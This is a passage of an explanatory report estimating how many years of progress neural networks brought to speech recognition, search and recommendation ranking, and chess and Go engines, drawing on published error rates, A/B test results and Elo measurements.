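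The idea of using neural networks this way dated from the 1980s. In Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, Dong Yu, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the change, explains that Gaussian systems began to outperform neural networks after researchers invented discriminative training, which adjusts a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, Vanhoucke (2012) calls what followed a "20-year dry-spell" and credits its end to more recorded speech, faster computers and a better understanding of how to train large networks.

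Deep networks first did well in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. George Dahl, a University of Toronto student, brought the method to Microsoft as an intern in 2010, where he and Dong Yu applied it to Bing voice searches. Frank Seide of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory heard Yu present the work that October and joined in. Seide, Yu and Gang Li then scaled the method up to telephone conversations.

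### Error rates before and after

The table shows the main results that Hinton and colleagues report. The standard measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, but the Bing figures are the share of sentences with any error. Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

| Test | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Neural network | Errors removed |
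|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test calls | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (network only) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |

Both methods were trained on the same speech in every test except Google's, where the Gaussian system was trained on much more. The Switchboard results come from *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011).

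The gain was smallest on YouTube and broadcast news, where the Gaussian systems already adapted to each speaker. The Gaussian system in the Switchboard comparison didn't adapt to speakers and processed each recording only once, so it was a fairly weak baseline. But that can't fully explain the gain on Switchboard. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists another group's results on the 2000 calls, in which a neural system again cut the error rate by about a third, from 18.6% with a much better Gaussian system to 12.6%.

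Even replacing this one component involved several changes. Seide and colleagues built up their network in stages and measured the error on the 2003 calls at each. With a single hidden layer and one frame of input, the error was 29.4%, worse than with the Gaussian mixtures. Adding five neighbouring frames on each side lowered it to 25.7%. Using seven hidden layers, with about the same total number of weights, lowered it to 19.6%, and more accurate training labels lowered it to 18.6%. A team that had tried only the single-layer version would have gained less than two points over the Gaussian mixtures, and might reasonably have concluded that the old method was fine.

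Pretraining, in which each layer first learns patterns in sound without labels, had attracted the most attention but turned out to matter less. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found simpler ways to train deep networks.

### What users got

Microsoft was the first to put the method into a commercial product. *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* (Knies, 2012) announced it on June 14, 2012, for the company's Audio Video Indexing Service. In tests, the network made 10–20% fewer errors than the best Gaussian systems and needed about 30% less processing time. It did well without the repeated passes through a recording that those systems used to adapt to the speaker.

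Google followed that summer with Jelly Bean, a new release of its Android phone software. Vanhoucke put the reduction in errors at over 20%, which is consistent with the 23% in the table, a figure measured on recordings from the live service. Bing Voice Search on Windows Phone switched in 2013. Knies reported in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that the service's word error rate fell by 15% and its speed doubled.

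To be deployed, the neural networks had to be fast as well as accurate, as Google Translate's later did. A neural network uses nearly all its weights for every frame, and an early version took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using special processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds, with no loss of accuracy.

Some users waited much longer for neural models. *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes how Google Voice, which transcribes voicemail, used Gaussian mixtures from its launch in 2009 until it moved to LSTMs in 2015. Its users skipped the first generation of neural models, so their jump was presumably larger and came three years later.

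### How many years of progress?

The companies did not publish yearly error rates for these products, so earlier progress has to be estimated from research on telephone speech. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43% for a good recognizer in 1995, 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000, and 15.2% for IBM's winning entry in a 2004 evaluation. Each figure comes from a different set of test calls, so the trend is rough.

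On the logarithmic scale already used for AlexNet, the conversion is:

years of progress = ln(old error ÷ new error) ÷ yearly fall in ln(error)

The error rate fell by about 11% a year from 1995 to 2004 (0.116 in natural log units), but by only about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004 (0.060).

| Gain | Years at the 1995–2004 rate | Years at the 2000–2004 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, equal data (27.4% to 18.5%) | 3.4 | 6.6 |
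| Google voice input (16.0% to 12.3%) | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Bing Voice Search (15% fewer errors) | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Microsoft's indexing service (10–20% fewer) | 0.9–1.9 | 1.8–3.7 |

All of these figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and they would be lower still if measured against the pace of the best years. From 2002 to 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called EARS to improve speech recognition. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the lowest error on the 2003 test calls fell from 20.4% to 16.1% in about a year, entirely with Gaussian mixtures. At that rate, the Switchboard gain equals 1.7 years of progress. *STT Overview* (Woodland, 2004) gives the programme's target as an average cut in errors of 27% a year, so Seide's result was only slightly more than DARPA wanted each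 year.

The estimate would be much larger if progress stopped after 2004. The US standards institute NIST ran the tests, and its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists the last one on telephone speech in autumn 2004. Later rounds covered only meetings. If the error rate stayed at 15.2% until 2010, the average fall since 2000 was 0.024 a year, and the Switchboard gain equals 16 years of progress at that rate. A stall is plausible, but it is hard to confirm because NIST held no telephone speech tests in those later years.

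The comparison with the best research systems looks quite different, because the first neural system on Switchboard probably didn't set a record. Its 18.5% error rate was for the "Fisher" part of the 2003 calls. IBM had reached 16.1% on the whole set seven years earlier, and the Fisher part was the easier one. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports that in 2004 the models of the American company BBN made errors on 17.9% of the words in the Fisher part and 24.9% of the words in the other part.

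IBM's system had about seven times as much training speech and adapted to each speaker. Hinton and colleagues include a Gaussian system with similar advantages, which scored 18.6% on the Fisher calls and 17.1% on the 2000 calls, close to the network's 18.5% and 16.1%. In 2011, the neural method mostly offered a way to reach the accuracy that the best laboratories already had, but with far less training speech and without adapting to each speaker. That was an improvement for phone services, which have to answer strangers immediately.

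### Was it the largest gain in decades?

In *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, Rick Rashid, then Microsoft's chief research officer, called the gain from neural acoustic models the most dramatic change in accuracy since hidden Markov models arrived in 1979. He had just shown the speech translation system to an audience in China, with errors down by over 30%. Microsoft slides from 2013 describe the gain as coming "after no improvement for 10+ years".

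The claim in the slides is wrong. Between 2003 and 2004, IBM's entry cut the lowest error rate on the 2003 calls by 21%, and Prasad and colleagues cut their own error rate on a different set by 23%, from 17.5% to 13.5%. Rashid's version is also hard to defend as it stands, because the error rate more than halved between 1995 and 2000, though that took many separate improvements.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim from Seide (2013), who called the method "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology" in the field in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Most of the progress in 2004 came from extra recordings. BBN attributed 3.5 points of its improvement to them, and between 0.3 and 0.5 points to each of four new techniques. IBM's main invention that year removed under 7% of errors. By comparison, the neural method's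 gain was exceptional, because it cut errors by a third by changing one component, with no extra data. Hinton and colleagues still considered the biggest advance to be the training algorithm that had made hidden Markov models practical nearly four decades earlier.

### After the switch

On the 2000 test calls, the error rate fell from Seide's 16.1% in 2011 to 8.0% in Saon and colleagues' 2015 system and 6.6% in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016). Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record*. That is about 17% fewer errors each year, compared with 11% before 2004. But Seide's system was behind the frontier when it appeared, since IBM had reached 15.2% in 2004. Measured from IBM's result, the error rate fell by an average of only 8% a year through 2017, slower than before 2004.

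The later gains also had many sources. Saon and colleagues trained on more than six times as much speech as Seide, combined different types of network, and got their largest improvement from better language models, which lowered the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%.

Saon and colleagues at IBM extended the historical trend and predicted human accuracy "within the next decade". Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced that its system had reached it, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). The forecast was too slow partly because the IBM team had assumed that people get about 4% of words wrong, a figure that Microsoft traced to a "personal communication". When Microsoft had professional transcribers do the test, they got 5.9% wrong. IBM's researchers disputed the announcement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017),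 partly because many speakers in the test calls also appear in the training data, which makes the machines look more accurate than they are.

The field next moved to end-to-end systems, in which one network converts sound into letters or words, without hidden Markov models or separate phone models. *Deep Speech* was an early example. Over the whole 2000 test, including harder calls between friends and relatives, it beat the best earlier result by 13%, but with more than seven times as much training speech. On the Switchboard calls, *Direct Acoustics-to-Word Models for English Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017) reports an error rate of 13.0% for a network that produced words directly, against 9.6% for one that used phones and a language model. Such word models need far more data, and the largest training sets have since grown. OpenAI's Whisper, an end-to-end Transformer from 2022, was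 trained on 680,000 hours of audio, over 2,000 times as much as Seide's network.

Google's public figures are little help in judging how much its products improved. VentureBeat (2019) lists word error rates of 23% for 2013, 8% for 2015 and 4.9% for 2017, with no new figure in the next two years. By these figures, errors fell by nearly 80% in four years, but in January 2017 Jeff Dean of Google said they had fallen by more than 30% since 2012 (VentureBeat, 2017). The company must have used different tests, and it is impossible to tell which came closer to what people experienced on their phones.

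Switchboard has almost no room left for another jump. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules. The best research system then had an error rate of 2.3%, and even commercial systems could score below 5%.

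## Search ranking and recommendation: large claims, small gains and a failed first try

Companies mostly judge a new version of a search engine or video feed by what users do with it, because they have no equivalent of the correct transcript that engineers use to check a speech recognizer. They can detect very small gains this way, but they rarely publish enough results for an outsider to work out a yearly rate of improvement.

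### How these products normally improve

The standard way to measure the effect of a change is the A/B test. A company randomly assigns some users to a new version, keeps others on the current one, and compares the two groups over the same period. Holidays and news events affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the usual routine, in which a team has an idea, tests it, then either ships the new version to everyone or discards it.

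Most ideas for improving deployed systems fail when tested. Kohavi (2014), then at Microsoft, reported that two thirds of the ideas tested there had no effect or made things worse. At Bing, Microsoft's already well-optimized search engine, the failure rate was 80–90%. The analytics company Amplitude gives success rates of about 10% for Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com.

Successful ideas usually bring tiny gains. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with 400 million daily users, has published many of its results. According to *KuaiFormer* (2024), Kuaishou's engineers are satisfied with a 0.1% increase in watch time, which is less than four seconds for someone who watches for an hour. Their new Transformer for finding candidate videos (retrieval) brought gains of 0.13% to 0.41% in different parts of the app, and they count it among the company's most significant retrieval experiments of 2024.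 *Divide and Conquer* (2023) describes a 2022 change that increased time in the app by 0.096%.

Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* reports that the top 2% of ideas at Bing produced 74.8% of the gains, a result from *A/B Testing* by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018). Such a product's past rate of improvement must therefore depend heavily on whether the chosen period includes one of these rare successes.

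An A/B test also measures only what the company chose to count, often for just a week. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified in an antitrust trial in October 2023 that people click on sensational headlines, so a search engine that simply followed its live tests would promote clickbait (transcript in The Capitol Forum, 2023). When Google makes its results more reliable, click metrics often get slightly worse. Google therefore relies mainly on about 16,000 human raters, who judge samples of search results using a 160-page guide.

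### BERT in Google Search

In October 2019 Google began to use BERT, a language model built from Transformers, to help rank search results and to choose the short extracts that sometimes appear above them. BERT interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* gives as one example the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system did not account for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil.

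Google called adding BERT to Search the biggest leap forward in five years and one of the biggest in the history of Search. It said BERT would improve how Search interprets one in ten English-language searches in the United States. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019) reports that Nayak also told Fortune it was the most positive single change in five years.

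These claims rank BERT above other changes without giving the size of any of them. Even the ranking is doubtful, because Nayak later testified that RankBrain, Google's first use of a large neural network in search ranking, was the biggest single launch he could remember. RankBrain dates from 2015, within the five years that the BERT claim covers, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless Nayak was comparing RankBrain only with earlier changes.

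Google almost certainly has the numbers to settle this. It combines the raters' judgments into an information satisfaction score from 0 to 100 and sets a yearly goal for improving it. Nayak told the court that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. In another transcript from The Capitol Forum (2023), lawyers discuss an estimate, which one witness thought too high, that Google led Bing by 3.9 points in March 2022. But the yearly goals remain confidential, and Google's announcement gave no score for BERT.

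Without those figures, nobody outside Google can convert the claim into years of progress. A half-point gain could be one year's worth or five, depending on the past rate. The share of searches affected doesn't help much either, because Google didn't say how much those searches improved. If BERT changed a tenth of the searches in the sample, they would have to improve by five points on average to raise the overall score by half a point.

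BERT was a single change in that Google added one powerful component to its existing ranking system, whereas the Translate team had rebuilt its whole system. Until 2015, Google's engineers had mostly written ranking formulas by hand so that they could understand why a search went wrong. By 2023 Search combined several hundred signals, such as the words on a page and the links to it. Notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) record that almost all of these signals were still hand-crafted, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank. Another Department of Justice exhibit identifies DeepRank as the model based on BERT.

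### Replacing hand-made features with sequences

Most recommendation systems work in two stages. Retrieval selects candidates from a huge catalogue, and ranking puts them in order. For about a decade, the main ranking models relied on thousands of features that engineers designed by hand, such as how often a user clicked on travel videos.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's alternative, called a generative recommender. It treats everything a user has seen and done as one long sequence and learns to predict what comes next, much as a language model does with words. Its well-known result, a 12.4% rise in the "main engagement event", was the largest of four. It came from an A/B test of ranking, in which the "main consumption event" also rose by 4.4%. The baseline was a production model that hundreds of people had worked on for years. When the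 new method replaced the main source of candidates in retrieval, the same two measures rose by 5.1% and 1.9%.

A 12.4% gain is still very large by the standards of the field. Zhai and colleagues consider an improvement of 0.001 in their offline prediction score significant because it generally leads to a gain of about 0.5% in the main product metrics, and 12.4% is about 25 times that. This rule is only a rough guide. Applying it to the new model's offline scores would have given estimated gains of about 7% in engagement and 10% in consumption.

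A standard Transformer would not have produced this result, because it kept breaking down during training for the ranking task. Attention weights normally add up to 1, which makes it hard for a model to distinguish a user who has watched one cooking video from a user who has watched fifty. Zhai and colleagues designed a form of attention without this restriction. They also had to give the model more information, because a version with only the items a user had interacted with, as in most earlier academic work, predicted consumption worse than the old production model did. The new ranking model used 285 times as much computation as the old one, which was practical only because of new algorithms for running it. With little compute, models that used hand-made features could still perform better.

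Gains varied widely even within one company, Kuaishou. An early GPT-style model for retrieval, described in *RecGPT* (2024), produced almost no gain. The company then developed OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations directly instead of passing candidates through separate stages. *OneRec* (2025) reports a test on 1% of the main page's traffic, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports a later test on 5%. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describe improvements to OneRec. Where the table gives two gains, the first is for the main app and the second for its Lite version.

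| New system | Baseline | Metric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style retrieval, tested July 2023 | Previous retrieval model | Watch time | 0.017% |
| OneRec, February 2025 | Multi-stage system | Total watch time | 1.68% |
| OneRec alone, June 2025 | Multi-stage system | Time in app | 0.01% / 0.06% |
| OneRec with a reward model, June 2025 | Multi-stage system | Time in app | 0.54% / 1.24% |
| OneRec-V2, August 2025 | First OneRec | Time in app | 0.467% / 0.741% |
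| OneRec with several decoders, July 2026 (Brazil) | OneRec with one decoder | Time in app per device | 0.37% |

In the June 2025 test, OneRec's generative model alone only matched the old system. That was impressive for one model against a chain of them, but users would hardly have noticed. Nearly all of the gain came from adding a reward model, which scores the generated recommendations and picks the best. With the reward model, watch time on the main app rose by 1.98%, almost four times the increase in time spent in the app. The choice of metric doesn't explain the difference from February, though, since OneRec alone raised watch time by only 0.07% in June. The baseline may have improved in between, or the tests may have covered different parts of the app.

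Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time in the app as significant, so OneRec's gains of 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Lite equal roughly 5 and 12 improvements of that size. If the company shipped ten such improvements a year, OneRec would equal about half a year of progress on the main app and a year and a quarter on Lite. The actual rate isn't public, but it would have to be very low for OneRec to reach AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. Within about two months, the second version added a further gain more than half as large as the first, which looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single jump.

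Meta's recent advertising results are harder to interpret because the company reports several changes together. Meta (2025) says that GEM, a large model for advertising, increased conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta mostly uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models that serve users. GEM's new architecture was four times as efficient as the original ranking models, but Meta also trained GEM on 16 times as many graphics processors. Meta (2026) reported that a ranking model launched in late 2025 increased conversions by 3% and click-through rate by 5% among targeted Instagram users.

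In August 2026, Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* reported cumulative gains of 6% in Instagram conversions, 3% in Facebook conversions and 3.5% in Facebook ad clicks. It credited these to sequence models "together with our broader model innovations". The three announcements don't give precise baselines and may overlap, so their gains can't reliably be added together. The compute used to train GEM had grown fourfold in 12 months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). Meta finds that its sequence model improves by a roughly constant amount each time compute grows by a given factor. If that continues, further gains should be fairly easy to predict.

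### Airbnb's failed first try

Airbnb's search first ranked homes with a formula that engineers wrote by hand. They replaced it with gradient boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. This gave one of the largest increases in bookings in the company's history. The team then tuned the new model for years, until most experiments had no effect. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes their attempt to get past this plateau with neural networks.

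The team began with complicated designs and had to abandon them. The first network they launched had one hidden layer of 32 units and used the same features and training objective as the trees. Bookings didn't change. At that point the new method had taken a lot of work, and its only benefit was proof that the software could handle live traffic.

The first breakthrough came from a new training objective. The original network had learned to predict 1 for a booked home and 0 for any other. The next network compared pairs of homes that the same guest had seen, one booked and one not, and learned to rank the booked home higher. Mistakes near the top of the list counted more, so moving the booked home from second place to first mattered more than moving it from tenth to ninth.

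Haldar and colleagues then noticed that their tree model and another kind of model were about as accurate as the network but favoured quite different homes. They fed the outputs of both into the network, which helped but made the system extremely complicated. Finally, they replaced this system with a plain network with two hidden layers, trained on ten times as much data (1.7 billion pairs).

Much of the work had little to do with architecture. Training on the trees' features had stalled at first because neural networks, unlike trees, are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. The graphics processors were also idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for data. Fixing this made training 17 times faster, which let the team use months of data instead of weeks. Haldar and colleagues concluded that they had needed to rethink the whole system around deep learning, which was not a "drop-in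 model replacement". They still preferred trees for medium-sized problems.

A company that had stopped after the first fair comparison would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as with the single-layer speech network that Seide's team tested. Airbnb took about two years to get from its first steps to the final network. Its old system had plateaued, so there is no useful way to convert the gain into years of progress.

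Success with one neural network didn't make the next ones easier. *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding layers had no effect, and neither did several popular designs, including some with attention. Three attempts to make the network favour cheaper homes reduced bookings by 1.5%, 1.6% and 0.67%. A design that first works out the ideal home for a given search, then looks for homes close to it, finally increased bookings by 0.6%. The team argues that a new architecture helps by fixing a particular weakness of the system it replaces, and another product may not have that weakness. For example, giving every item its own learned description works well for videos, which can have millions of views, but it failed at Airbnb, where a home can have at most 365 bookings a year.

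### The replacements nobody announces

The public knows about Airbnb's failed first network mainly because a later one succeeded. Haldar and colleagues say they had more failures than successes, but they describe only two of the failures in detail. A company whose new model never beats the old one has little reason to publish. It keeps the old model, and users don't learn that it tried another.

Any list of famous jumps is a misleading guide to how often a new architecture improves results, because companies tend to announce gains and not failures. AI Impacts' sample of older technologies has a similar problem. Suppose ten companies try the same new method. Eight see no change, and two gain 5% and announce it. Judging by the announcements, the method works every time and gains 5%, but it worked for only one company in five, and the average gain across all ten was 1%.

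The success rate for new architectures is unknown. The failure rates from Bing and elsewhere cover ideas of every kind, most of them probably much smaller than a change of core method. Companies also have more reason to persist with a large project after a bad result, as Airbnb did. A neural network that fails its first A/B test may therefore still have a good chance of replacing the existing system within a few years, even if the next test is likely to fail too.

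## Chess and Go engines: one to two years of progress in one game, about ten in the other

Chess engines are much easier to study than search engines and video feeds, because the developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, publish their tests. Stockfish is free and runs on ordinary computers and phones. In August 2020 its developers switched from a formula to a small neural network for judging positions. They measured the effect of this change over 100,000 games, to within about two Elo points.

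Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76%.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines a search with an evaluation function. The search tries the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops partway, and the evaluation function scores how good the position is for one side. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player chooses the best option at every turn.

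Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the decision. For example, once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't look at the other replies. A more accurate evaluation function helps the engine judge each position, but if the function is also slower, the engine has time to examine fewer positions.

Up to version 11, people wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand. *Chess AI* (2021) lists the placement and activity of the pieces and the phase of the game among the concepts the function used. Since early 2013, developers have tested their changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, where a modified version plays thousands of games against the current one. The Chess Programming Wiki counts 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018. In 2019 one volunteer connected a data centre, and Fishtest peaked at 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600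 games a minute. Version 11 contained hundreds of changes and was 50 Elo stronger than version 10, which had come out almost 14 months earlier.

### A network for ordinary processors

The replacement came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Nasu (2018) explains in *EUNN* that most of the strongest shogi programs used a linear evaluation function. Machine learning had set a weight for each arrangement of three pieces, and the program added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. This was fast, but a sum can't reflect that an arrangement is useful in one situation and worthless in another. A neural network can reflect this, but the large convolutional networks that had succeeded in Go were too slow without graphics processors.

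Nasu designed a small network instead and called it NNUE, the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as whether the player's king is on one particular square and an enemy rook on another. Nasu's shogi version has 125,388 inputs. The first layer converts them into 256 numbers from each player's point of view, and these 512 numbers pass through two layers of 32 units each to produce a single evaluation.

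A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program doesn't recalculate the first layer from scratch:

new values = old values − weights of inputs that switched off + weights of inputs that switched on

A king move takes more computation than other moves, because every input for that side includes the king's square. Nasu's layer sizes imply about 32 million weights in the first layer and 17,440 in the rest, so nearly all the weights are in the layer that takes little computation to update. The program also stores the weights as small integers, as Google did for translation. Nasu sized the network to evaluate as many positions per second as the linear method.

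The updating method also adds a lot of strength in chess. When Stockfish's developers switched it off in a 2023 version, the engine slowed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second, according to Stockfish's *Useful data*, and lost about 68 Elo. Without this method, replacing the old formula with a neural network in 2020 might have gained little.

A shogi programmer known as Nodchip added NNUE to Stockfish 10 in 2019 as a proof of concept. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, interest grew after May 2020, when more people began to train and test networks. They trained these partly on Stockfish's own evaluations. The network learned to predict the score that the old engine reached after searching to a moderate depth, so it could recognize some of what had previously taken a search to find. The first neural speech recognizers also depended on the older systems for their training.

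### The August 2020 tests

Stockfish's developers played the engine with its new evaluation, NNUE, against the same engine with its old one. In the first test, each side had 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. NNUE won 24,193 of the 60,000 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 92.8 Elo, plus or minus 2.1. In the second test, each side had twice as much time and eight processor threads, and the gain was 89.5 Elo across 40,000 games.

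Only the evaluation function differed in these tests, so they are better evidence for a single cause than any available for Google Translate. NNUE produced this gain even though it roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine per second.

The NNUE patch's gain of 92.8 Elo was much larger than that of an ordinary patch. One that the developers accepted in May 2025 gained 3.4 Elo in games at the same speed as the first test, and 1.2 in longer games. But Stockfish accumulates many such patches every year. In 2021 its developers estimated that the engine had gained about 400 Elo in five years, or 80 a year. At that rate, the NNUE patch was equal to about 1.2 years of progress.

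That rate includes the jump. Without the 92.8 points, Stockfish gained about 307 Elo in the five years, or 61 a year, and the patch equals 1.5 years of progress at this lower rate. The period also includes almost a year of improvements to the new network, which weren't possible under the old method. A baseline ending before August 2020 would exclude both the jump and these improvements.

### The record release by release

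The table shows each version's gain over the previous one. The figures up to version 15 come from a tournament that Stockfish's developers ran with very short games (5 seconds plus a twentieth of a second per move). The ranges cover three collections of opening positions. The later figures are the maximum gains in the developers' announcements of versions 16, 17, 18 and 19.

| Version | Released | Gain in Elo |
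|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 87–97 |
| 9 | February 2018 | 40–50 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 56–64 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 24–32 |
| 12, the first with NNUE | September 2020 | 174–217 |
| 13 | February 2021 | 65–78 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 67–77 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 42–74 |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 |

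From version 7, which the Chess Programming Wiki dates to January 2, 2016, to version 11, Stockfish gained 51 to 60 Elo a year, depending on the openings. At those rates, the NNUE patch equals 1.6 to 1.8 years of progress. In another set of tests, run at the same speed as the first NNUE test, Stockfish gained 225 Elo from version 7 to version 10. That is 77 Elo a year over 2.9 years, which makes the patch equal to 1.2 years of progress.

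The result is similar when measured over the engine's whole history. *PAWN* (2026), which studies how neural networks value chess pieces, puts the first Stockfish at 2747 Elo and version 18 at 3692. That is a gain of 945 points in about 17 years, or 55 a year, and at that rate the patch's gain equals 1.7 years of progress. All of these baselines give a result between one and two years.

Version 12 as a whole gained more, 174–217 Elo, which equals 3.0 to 3.6 years of earlier progress, or 2.4 to 3.0 years after subtracting the seven and a half months since version 11. But part of that gain came from ordinary patches from the first half of 2020, several weeks of network improvements, and what Stockfish's developers call "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

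Outside testers who gave the engines more time found smaller gains. In the forum thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, reported a gain over version 11 of 116 Elo in 500 games on one thread and 112 Elo in 426 games on four threads. He thought the lead over the last build without the network was less than 100 Elo, and that version 11 would need to run three to four times as fast to catch up. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers tried both versions on a 1937 chess problem that engines find hard. Version 12 found the winning move in 38 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 54 seconds for version 11.

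An earlier test found hardly any difference between Stockfish with and without NNUE. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* describes a 600-game tournament on Chess.com between Stockfish 11, Stockfish with NNUE, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with a much larger network. Leela finished three points above an even score, the NNUE version exactly even, and Stockfish 11 three below. A 90-Elo lead should have been obvious in that many games, so either the early network was weaker or Chess.com's conditions suited it less well. Copeland still accepted the Fishtest figure of more than 100 Elo over Stockfish 11 and equated it with about two years of traditional improvement.

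Chess engines had improved steadily for decades before this. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, using ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. The largest jump it mentions, four years' worth in 2008, was partly an artefact, because the association introduced a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3. The series ends before NNUE, but adding Stockfish 12 would not change the finding.

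### A faster trend, then a slower one

After the switch, Stockfish improved a little over twice as fast as before, gaining between 107 and 137 Elo a year from version 12 to version 15. The new method gave developers much more to improve. For version 14 they enlarged the network, let it specialize in different phases of the game, and trained it on billions of positions that Leela, a rival engine, had evaluated. Leela was built to reproduce AlphaZero, the self-taught program from the AI company DeepMind.

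The faster trend lasted less than two years. From version 15 to version 19, Stockfish gained at most 186 Elo in 4.4 years, or about 42 a year, which is slower than before NNUE. An outside test suggests an even lower rate. Schröder reports in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that version 15 scored 37.1% in 3,000 games against version 18, a difference of 92 Elo, or about 24 a year. Another patch that gained 93 Elo today would equal two to four years of recent progress.

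Part of this slowdown may come from the Elo scale. When strong engines start from balanced positions, they draw most of their games, which hides improvements. When Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 in games of a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, version 17 led by 164 Elo with one set of openings and by only 72 with another. With 16 times as much time, version 14 played about as well as version 17. The engine has clearly kept improving, but its pace is hard to compare with that of ten years ago.

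The developers kept the old evaluation function in the program for more than three years after the switch and removed it in version 16.1, in February 2024.

### Go: the estimate for AlphaZero

Neural networks had a far larger effect in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional player Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself, and AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi. The public couldn't use these research systems, so their results show progress at the research frontier rather than in a product like Stockfish.

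The AI researcher Paul Christiano worked out the size of the jump in Go in September 2021, during a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI might advance. He first measured it in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game to make it even. Go programs had gained about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015, and by 2012 they had reached the level of a strong amateur, 4 to 5 dan. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger, one of which came from more hardware, so its gain was roughly in line with the earlier rate.

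Christiano estimated that the self-taught version then added about 8 more stones, putting DeepMind 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed 3 of these stones to compute and concluded that the program had arrived five or six years early.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He argued that Elo was the obvious measure, and that anyone who converts it into stones afterward may have searched for a measure that makes the past look predictable. He asked what the chess graph would look like if people measured progress in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as 5 dan under normal conditions, and thought that going from there to the level of a top professional was an enormous step for four years. The figure of 8 stones surprised him too, since he wouldn't have been shocked if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving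 him nine.

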